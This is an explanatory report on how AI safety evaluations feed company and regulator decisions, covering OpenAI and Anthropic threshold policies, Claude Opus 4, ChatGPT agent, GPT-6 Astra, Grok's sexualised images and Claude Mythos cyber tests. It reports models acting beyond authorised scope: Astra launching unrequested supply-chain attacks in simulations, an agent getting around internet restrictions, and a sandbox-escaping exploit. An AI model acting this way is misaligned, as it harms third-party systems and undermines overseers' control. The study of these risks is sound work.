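The interviews contain only indirect evidence of safetywashing. One developer thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another feared that the scores could give model developers "a false sense" of safety. Neither comment shows how many benchmarks mostly track capability. Developers can check whether a particular benchmark does by comparing its scores with general capability scores across many models. If the two are almost perfectly correlated, the safety score adds little information. A fairer test of a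 company's safety work would compare the same model with and without the safety training.

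## Tests tied to company safety thresholds

Researchers who publish safety benchmarks often never learn whether anyone uses them. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to avoid this with some of their own tests by promising in advance how they will respond to certain results. These dangerous-capability evaluations check whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack or building a biological weapon. Since May 2025 the two companies have added safeguards to several models, restricted access to one and held back another. Company executives made the final decision each time, and Anthropic has meanwhile dropped its promise to stop if it lacks adequate safeguards.

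### What the companies promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Each kind has two thresholds, or capability levels at which OpenAI has said it will add safeguards or stop.

| Capability | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Meaningfully helps someone with basic technical training create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
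| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

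OpenAI can release a model rated High only with safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In April 2025, the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt development of any such model until it had.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar structure in 2025. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

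Companies can't directly test whether a model could help a novice build a weapon without giving a novice that help, so they run safer tests of related skills and decide beforehand which scores would worry them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes rule-out tests, where a low score gives the company confidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability, from rule-in tests, which are harder to run and where a high score is evidence that the model has it. A model can score too high on the rule-out tests for the company to dismiss the danger, but not high enough on the rule-in tests to confirm it.

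### Who makes the decision

A result passes through several groups of people before anything happens to the model.

| Step | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, from April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | The Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report | Staff run automated tests and compile a report |
| Review | A separate internal team criticises the report | The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, rates the model or asks for deeper tests, then assesses the safeguards |
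| Decision | The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive | OpenAI's leadership |
| Oversight | The board and a trust that helps choose its members | A committee of the board |

OpenAI's leadership can reject the advisory group's recommendation. At Anthropic, one of the two people who decide is the chief executive, who is also responsible for running the business. Neither process gives an outside tester a veto. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they may notice if leadership overrules the group, and they can report a suspected breach.

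The advisory group considers test scores alongside other evidence, including how sound each test is, so scores alone don't determine a rating. This lets the group correct for a bad test, but it also makes it easier to explain away an inconvenient result.

OpenAI can also lower its requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In May 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* pointed out that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules on frontier AI.

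### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards. One of the main tests was an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

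The control group scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group 63 percent, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rule out the danger. This was sensible with such small groups, since a control group average of 22 percent instead of 25 would have put the uplift at 2.86, above the limit.

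The other results were mixed:

| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the danger out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |

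Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, had also beaten the experts on the virology questions, and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2, so a high score on one test was not enough to bring in stricter safeguards. Everyone in the uplift trial also made critical errors in their plans, which suggests that Opus 4 was still an unreliable guide.

Anthropic called its decision "precautionary" because it had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. The choice was less optional than that word suggests. Anthropic's announcement said that its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that the company had not yet found to be sufficiently far below one.

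The new safeguards included classifiers, which monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of weapons-related content. They sometimes block legitimate questions too. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights from theft, it required two people to authorise access and began limiting how fast data could leave its systems, because a thief would have to copy a very large file. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

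Anthropic tested and released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, but Sonnet 4's uplift was only 1.70, and the company kept it under ASL-2. The different treatment matched the two models' results, which is good evidence that testing affected the decision. But *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic started putting the safeguards in place earlier, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model, because it expected a later one to need them. The trend across models seems to have prompted the expensive preparations, and the final tests helped decide which model got the safeguards.

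AISI and its American counterpart, since renamed CAISI, tested Opus 4 before release. Anthropic also promised them a nearly complete copy of its internal report on the model's capabilities. The public could check much less, because Anthropic withheld some thresholds and results it considered too sensitive.

### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted without proof, and its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

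ChatGPT Agent did little better than earlier models on most of OpenAI's tests. It didn't beat them on 350 virology questions, where even the older GPT-4o scored above the human average. It scored higher than the earlier models on questions about faulty laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42 percent. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside review, also found the agent's results similar to those of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

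OpenAI explained that its previous models had already been close to the threshold. Several improvements that might each look minor could together take a model across it. Wei described this danger, in which each release is slightly riskier than the last and nobody reacts.

Some of the evidence came from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested a version of the agent without the usual refusals. It rated the agent about equal to o3 on most tasks but better at those that required finding and combining several sources. On ten very hard biology questions of this kind, the agent got four right and o3 an average of 1.5. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which biased the comparison against o3. During the testing, the product also began answering some questions after only about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell.

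OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. The experts thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They also thought that complete beginners would still need practical skills, and that the agent's mistakes could delay even semi-experienced people by months.

The High rating activated the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. According to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, this was the first time OpenAI had cited safeguards, and not just a lack of dangerous capabilities, as grounds for calling a system safe. The quality of the safeguards therefore matters much more. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists SecureBio as the outside tester for biology and notes that OpenAI pays people who report ways around its biological safeguards.

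The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting before it had definitive evidence. OpenAI later gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its then-unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. In *Path to Astra*, published at the start of September, OpenAI rated Astra as its first Critical model for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days after the rating. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

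AISI tested Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web reported the results on 28 September. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on systems outside its assignment, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures suggest what Astra might do without safeguards, but they don't show how often the public version would behave this way. The release had begun more than three weeks before the report, so customers couldn't have used the figures at that point.

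OpenAI's April 2025 framework did not define adequate safeguards for a Critical model. Nobody could have determined from it whether restricted access would be enough, so outsiders had little basis for judging the company's decision.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. These tests concerned the model's tendencies, while OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its High and Critical thresholds for capabilities and has none for obedience. The framework lists reliable instruction-following as one possible safeguard against a capable model causing harm on its own. If a model lacks that safeguard, OpenAI has to rely on others, such as close monitoring or restricted permissions.

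This is the clearest of the four cases of a company giving up something valuable because of a test, but also the hardest to check, because the evidence is a press report about unpublished results. OpenAI had also just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, so the tests may not have been the only reason for the delay.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

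Adding a classifier costs a company much less than stopping work on its best model. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, and that it had eased the restrictions to avoid slowing development. The new policy relies on published safety plans and risk reports.

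The case for the change is that a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped while its rivals continued, they would build equally dangerous models, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and Anthropic would lose its influence over the industry. Some early supporters of threshold policies had hoped that governments would eventually require every company to stop at the same point, but political support for slowing AI fell well short of what they wanted.

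This is a reasonable argument against one company pausing alone, but accepting it removes the promise when the promise would matter most, because companies are most tempted to release a dangerous model when a competitor is close behind. Every leading developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause. A lead is also hard for outsiders to measure, so they would struggle to tell whether Anthropic had kept even the weaker promise.

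OpenAI's rule about rivals follows similar reasoning but has stricter conditions. OpenAI must confirm that another company has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and its own safeguards must still be stronger than that company's. A close race alone does not meet these conditions. The Future of Life Institute still counts OpenAI among the companies that have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

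Neither of the 2025 decisions had tested a pledge of this kind, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had safeguards ready when they released their models. Anthropic's record with Opus 4 is therefore good evidence that it would add safeguards after a worrying result, but not that it would have stopped if it had lacked them.

### Results with and without safeguards

Under a threshold policy, a company has to test a model without safeguards to find out which safeguards it needs, and then test it with them in place to find out whether they work. OpenAI's framework calls for a separate report on each set of results.

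Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, explain why either set can mislead by itself. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be capable of answering, and somebody could steal its weights or find a jailbreak, a way past its safeguards. Another model may look harmless only because it knows little. A developer that never tests that model's safeguards could reuse weak ones in a more capable successor.

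To illustrate this, they tested four models on chemistry questions related to dangerous knowledge. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone might make while trying to build a chemical weapon, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
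| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous based on their knowledge alone, but o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged only on compliance. GPT-4o had the most worrying combination of knowledge and compliance, while o1's safety depended heavily on its refusals and on OpenAI keeping the weights secure.

The example is not a formal safety assessment. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough for the public models to answer. Their thresholds for concern, 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, were arbitrary. They also compared what companies had published about their models. OpenAI had reported results with and without safeguards for o1. Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google had reported only results with safeguards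 for Gemini 1.5.

Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4 with and without its ASL-3 safeguards. The model responded harmlessly to 98.43 percent of clearly harmful requests without the safeguards and 98.76 percent with them, a small difference with overlapping margins of error. But the test covered many subjects, from hate speech to cyberattacks, and the safeguards were meant to affect only weapons, so the overall rates could make it seem that they did almost nothing. When Anthropic reran the biology requests, the safeguards blocked every harmful response. These were simple, single requests, however, so the result doesn't show how the safeguards would hold up against a persistent attacker.

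### Are evaluations worth the effort?

The critic whose forum essay came up earlier sees little value in outside evaluations until the law bans dangerous systems. He also thinks they do harm, because they divert money and talent from campaigns for such a ban and shift the burden of proof. He believes companies should have to show that their systems are safe, whereas outside testing lets them continue until somebody finds a danger. He knew of no model that had been blocked, delayed or restricted because of an external test.

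The 2025 decisions add to the evidence that companies sometimes act on test results when no law requires it. Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards that cost them money and inconvenienced some users. But the companies relied mainly on tests they had commissioned or run, so their decisions are weaker evidence against his criticism of independent testers. Anthropic's February revision also supports his argument, because it shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise to pause before anyone has seen whether it would keep it.

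The burden of proof was more mixed than he suggests. Anthropic gave Opus 4 stronger safeguards because it could not show that the model was safe enough without them, which is close to the rule he wants. However, Anthropic chose the tests, set the thresholds and judged the results, and the lack of proof led to more safeguards, not a halt. His objection applies better to outside testers. SecureBio had to look for problems in a product that changed during testing, and people may take a failure to find a problem as evidence that there isn't one.

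None of the four decisions clearly contradicts his claim that no external test has blocked a model. SecureBio's findings were part of the evidence for ChatGPT agent's rating, and AISI tested both Opus 4 and Astra, but all three products went on sale. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. His word "constrained" is harder to defend, since SecureBio's work may have contributed to the safeguards on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would have chosen a lower rating without that work.

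Leicht supports evaluations but worries about how people produce and use them. He was writing when o1 was current and no jurisdiction required a model to pass a particular test before release. The same donors, he notes, fund testing organisations and the policy groups that lobby for more testing, which opponents can easily present as self-interest. He also thinks testers have an incentive to look for frightening capabilities, because those results attract journalists and make the developer's product sound impressive. OpenAI's Critical cyber rating is a warning, but customers can also take it as a sign that Astra is exceptionally good at a valuable skill. Publicity is unlikely to have been OpenAI's only motive, because the company also accepted real restrictions.

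Leicht's warning about misreading fits the 2025 decisions. He expects worried readers to focus on what a model did and sceptical readers to focus on the artificial test conditions. Readers could also disagree about whether an uplift of 2.53 is a near miss or within the acceptable range. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a similar argument over tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. A critical report found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes or lacked control conditions. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, then dismissed the evaluations as "effectively designed to grab headlines."

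Leicht also sees a political risk in people getting used to alarming results. If o1 caused no visible harm after testers had raised concerns, for example, opponents of regulation could cite it as a reason to ignore the next warning. He would like evaluators to end with a recommendation, from unrestricted release to no release, and to specify whether their concern is about the current model or about where the technology is heading. Threshold policies partly do this, since a High or Critical rating requires specific actions. OpenAI's reasoning about ChatGPT agent also shows that a company can respond to a gradual trend. But the company makes the recommendation, and an outside tester's finding has no fixed consequence.

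Defenders of evaluations reply that lawmakers find it easier to pass a binding rule when competent testers and workable methods already exist. Consistent with this, OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework before California's frontier AI law took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with it, is designed to meet the requirements of that law and the EU's Code of Practice. Companies had shown that they could write and follow such policies, which probably made it harder to call the legal duties impractical. This evidence concerns the companies' internal practices more than outside testers, and it doesn't show that the laws would have failed without either. So far the laws have copied the published safety framework, which is the less demanding part of the idea, and neither California nor Illinois sets a test result at which a company must hold back a model.

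## Counts of sexualised images made with Grok

In January 2026, three outside groups estimated how many sexualised images users were making with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on the social network X, which xAI owns. These estimates measured actual use of a product, whereas companies' threshold tests measure what a model could do if misused. The highest estimate, from the nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), was about three million images in eleven days. X restricted Grok and several governments opened investigations, but most of this happened before CCDH published its figure.

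### Three estimates

Grok has a public account on X. A user can reply to somebody's photograph and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok posts the altered image publicly. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

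The first of the three counts came from AI Forensics, a nonprofit in Paris. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering them by content. Bouchaud used a Google model to classify whether each one showed a person in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares, but a sample that small has a margin of error of about ten percentage points for a share near one half.

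The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual. CCDH drew a random sample and, according to the security news site Red Hot Cyber, classified it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

| | AI Forensics | The New York Times | CCDH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published | 5 January | 22 January | 22 January |
| Images examined | About 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
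| Period | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January |
| Checks by hand | 100 images | A selection | Every image of a child |
| What counted | People in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual pose, in revealing clothing or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual |
| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

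The Times and CCDH each multiplied the share of images they found to be sexualised by the total number Grok had posted. The Times took its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. CCDH's results, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, imply that CCDH used a total of about 4.62 million. Its sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, 101 of them of children.

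The Times, women: 0.41 × 4.4 million = 1.8 million

CCDH, everyone: 12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = 3.0 million

CCDH, children: 101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million = 23,300

### How certain are the totals?

CCDH's main figure has a small sampling error. With a random sample of 20,000 images, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so the true number could plausibly be between 19,000 and 28,000.

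The classifier is a larger source of error. Red Hot Cyber gives its F1 score as 95 percent. F1 combines how often the classifier was right when it labelled an image sexualised and what share of the sexualised images it detected. If that score applies to the main count, the true total would be between about 2.7 million, if every mistake was a false alarm, and about 3.3 million, if every mistake was a missed image.

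The definition matters even more. The Times's 41 percent is well below CCDH's 65 percent at least partly because the Times counted only women. In Bouchaud's sample, 53 percent of images showed people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying these gives about 43 percent of all images, close to the Times's figure. The agreement is reassuring because the groups used different models and covered mostly different days.

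None of these counts shows how many people had objected to an image or would have. The news aggregator Particle.news reports in *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* that CCDH did not assess consent, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would have counted if it had been in the sample. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of posts mentioning Grok were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. This suggests that consent was often missing, though those posts included ordinary questions as well as requests for images.

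Summaries by others often dropped these distinctions. An AI-written entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described all three million images as "non-consensual" (OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026)). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure was a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition included swimwear, so some of the images may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

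### What happened before the totals came out

Many of these dates come from a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 December | Grok's account posts an "apology" for sexualised images of two young girls |
| 2 January | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 January | AI Forensics publishes its count, and the British communications regulator Ofcom contacts X |
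| 7 January | Wired reports that people make far more explicit images on Grok's own website |
| 8 January | The European Commission extends an order for X to keep its internal documents on Grok |
| 8 or 9 January | X limits Grok's image tools to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
| 14 January | California's attorney general announces an investigation, and X announces limits on images of real people in revealing clothing |
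| 16 January | California orders xAI to stop making and distributing the images |
| 22 January | The Times and CCDH publish their totals |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 3 February | The British data protection regulator opens an investigation |

The totals were published on 22 January, so they cannot have caused any earlier action, including both of X's restrictions. CCDH's sample ran to at least 8 January, after the French investigation began and Ofcom first contacted X, so even a private preview of the totals could not have prompted either. Eunews (2026) reports that the European Parliament also announced before publication, in mid-January, that it would push for a ban on "nudifier" apps, which make nude images of people from ordinary photographs.

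AI Forensics published early enough to influence some of these decisions, and California seems to have used its figures in its letter to xAI. According to ConsumerAffairs' *California orders xAI's Grok to halt alleged deepfake abuse*, the state cited an analysis of roughly 20,000 images made between Christmas and New Year, more than half of which showed people in minimal clothing. ConsumerAffairs doesn't name the analysis, but the description matches Bouchaud's study, and this match is the best evidence that a regulator used one of the counts. However, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* mostly describes news reports of altered photographs and the "spicy mode" that xAI had advertised for explicit content, so the state would probably have acted without the count.

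Ofcom said it was investigating because of "widespread reports" and cited no number. The Commission's announcement, as quoted in Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), doesn't give one either. The Commission opened its case four days after the totals were published, so they could have affected the timing. But it had already ordered X to keep its documents on Grok, and four days is very little time to prepare a formal case. The US House Judiciary Committee's records for 4 February include the Times article, so the figures at least reached Congress.

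### X's restrictions and xAI's position

AI Forensics measured Grok's images again after X's first restriction, which limited the tool to paying users. On 13 and 14 January, under 10 percent showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. The restriction would reduce the number of images but wouldn't obviously change what they showed, so the drop suggests that X was already blocking some requests when it announced its second restriction.

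The restrictions left large gaps. Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026) reports that Grok still made sexualised images privately when Reuters tested it on 16 January. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the separate app and website still made sexual images. Reports differ on the scope of the second restriction. The Times understood it to cover everyone who used Grok's account on X, while the Associated Press, cited in Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images*, reported that it applied only where such images are illegal.

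X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This puts the responsibility on users, although AI Forensics found that they could get sexualised images with simple requests, without tricking the system. *California orders Musks xAI to stop sexualized deepfakes* (News, 2026) quotes Musk as saying he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." His statement doesn't contradict or address the counts, which included images of children in swimwear and underwear.

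X and xAI did not respond to the Times's questions about the estimates. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over how it collected data for earlier research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the estimates came out.

### Why authorities could act so quickly

The victims of the Grok images were identifiable, and some were objecting publicly under the images, whereas a laboratory test usually estimates harm that might happen to unknown people. Officials could see what was wrong from the posts without interpreting a score, and researchers could collect the posts without a contract with xAI.

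The authorities also had laws to apply, whereas no comparable law covers a model that scores too high on virology questions. Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act had required platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to have a site blocked, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). CalMatters' *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that a California law against pornographic deepfakes had taken effect two weeks before the attorney general's letter.

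X could respond within days by blocking requests and restricting who could make them, without retraining or withdrawing the model. These limits might still reduce engagement, which X's head of product had just announced was the highest in the company's history.

These advantages applied mostly to the social network. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. AI Forensics pointed out a similar gap in the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large platforms such as X but did not cover Grok's own app and website. X tightened Grok's restrictions first where regulators had the most power, although the images were also most visible there.

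### The investigations since January

Ofcom planned its own tests of X and Grok rather than relying on outside counts. Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists a "behavioural audit" scheduled for February and March, in which the regulator's researchers would use accounts they controlled. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could sometimes see pornography on X. It told the company, which fixed the problem immediately. This had little to do with Grok, but it shows that X could quickly correct a specific fault when a regulator with the power to fine it reported one.

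In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content. It had not yet reached even a provisional decision on whether X broke the law. The Commission's case was also undecided when Vergnolle, who studies the Digital Services Act, published her article on 3 December. She notes that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

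In March, a Dutch court ruled that Grok must be disabled in the Netherlands, according to Dutch News' *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps* (2026). Particle.news' *EU backs ban on AI nudifier tools* describes a narrower order to stop making non-consensual sexual images, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI and X under their consumer protection laws, accusing the companies of removing Grok's safeguards, according to Focal News' *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's xAI and X Over Grok's Sexualized Deepfakes* (2026).

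### The EU ban

The most lasting result so far is a new prohibition in the EU's AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act did not include one. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added a ban to their negotiating positions in March 2026.

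That month the Commission had confirmed in a letter that existing EU law did not ban AI systems that can make sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* says this admission gave the amendment its political impetus. The scandal drew political attention to the problem, but there is little evidence that the counts themselves mattered. Journalists quoted CCDH's figure of three million in covering the March votes, but the recitals that justify the ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) refer to the "widespread use" of such systems without giving a number or naming Grok.

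The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent. Nobody may sell a system intended to make such material, or use any system to make it. A company also may not sell a general system that foreseeably and repeatably makes it unless the system has reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse. Violators face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

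For adults, the ban leaves out partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it wouldn't cover many of the bikini pictures in the three counts. The researchers counted a much broader category than the EU banned, so three million is not an estimate of how many images would now be illegal.

On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifier apps, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*). The same morning, Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the ten most visited nudifier websites were still available in Germany and Italy. In a test of ten sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, none rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. These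 results don't prove a violation, because the law protects identifiable people. Testing for one directly would mean making a nude image of a real person, so Mantzarlis suggests letting testers use photographs that volunteers have donated for the purpose.

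## Claude Mythos Preview and the financial regulators

In April 2026, American financial officials acted on a danger they knew mainly from tests, whereas people who appeared in Grok's images were already objecting in public by the time researchers counted them. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of several of the largest American banks to warn them about the model. They were probably reacting to Anthropic's results, which the company had described to officials beforehand. British government testers confirmed part of the danger within a week. But the meeting placed no new duties on banks, and the executive order that President Trump signed in June relies on AI companies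 to volunteer.

### What Anthropic measured

Most large programs contain flaws that their makers don't know about. An attacker has to find one and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to do harm, such as taking control of a computer. Finding flaws and writing exploits are separate skills. A month before the announcement, Anthropic wrote that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

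In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the new model search real programs for unknown flaws, because it had come close to the maximum score on most of their benchmarks and couldn't have memorised flaws that nobody had found. They report thousands of flaws of high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, which cost less than $20,000 in total. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight, and had a working exploit the next morning.

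Outsiders could check very little of this in April. Software makers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and publishing the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. Anthropic promised to release each of these reports within 135 days of telling the software's maker about the flaw. Anyone can then use the hash to confirm that Anthropic had the same report in April, but readers will still have to judge whether the flaw was serious.

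The figure of "thousands" also depends on the model's own severity ratings. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's rating on 89 percent. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but Anthropic sends its reviewers the flaws it considers most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest. Carlini and colleagues say only that they would have thousands of severe flaws if the reviewers' level of agreement held for the remaining reports.

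The more conventional tests compared Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6:

| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym: reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions | 83% | 67% |
| Write working exploits for known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser | 181 successes | 2 successes in several hundred attempts |
| Take complete control of fully patched programs, from about 1,000 open-source projects | 10 programs | None |

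Anthropic also reports in the system card that the model attempted 35 challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark of security puzzles, and solved each one on all ten tries. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the best models. The CyberGym gap may be smaller than it looks, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses a revised score of 74 percent for Opus 4.6.

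None of these scores measures an attack on a defended organisation. For the Firefox test, Anthropic removed protections including the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Nearly every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already patched. The ten fully patched programs are more realistic targets, but a bank also has staff and software watching for intruders.

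In tests by outsiders whom Anthropic does not name, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. In a harder test, it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. That is reassuring about well-maintained systems, but Carlini and colleagues describe another case in which the model wrote an exploit that escaped both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

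### AISI's simulated attack

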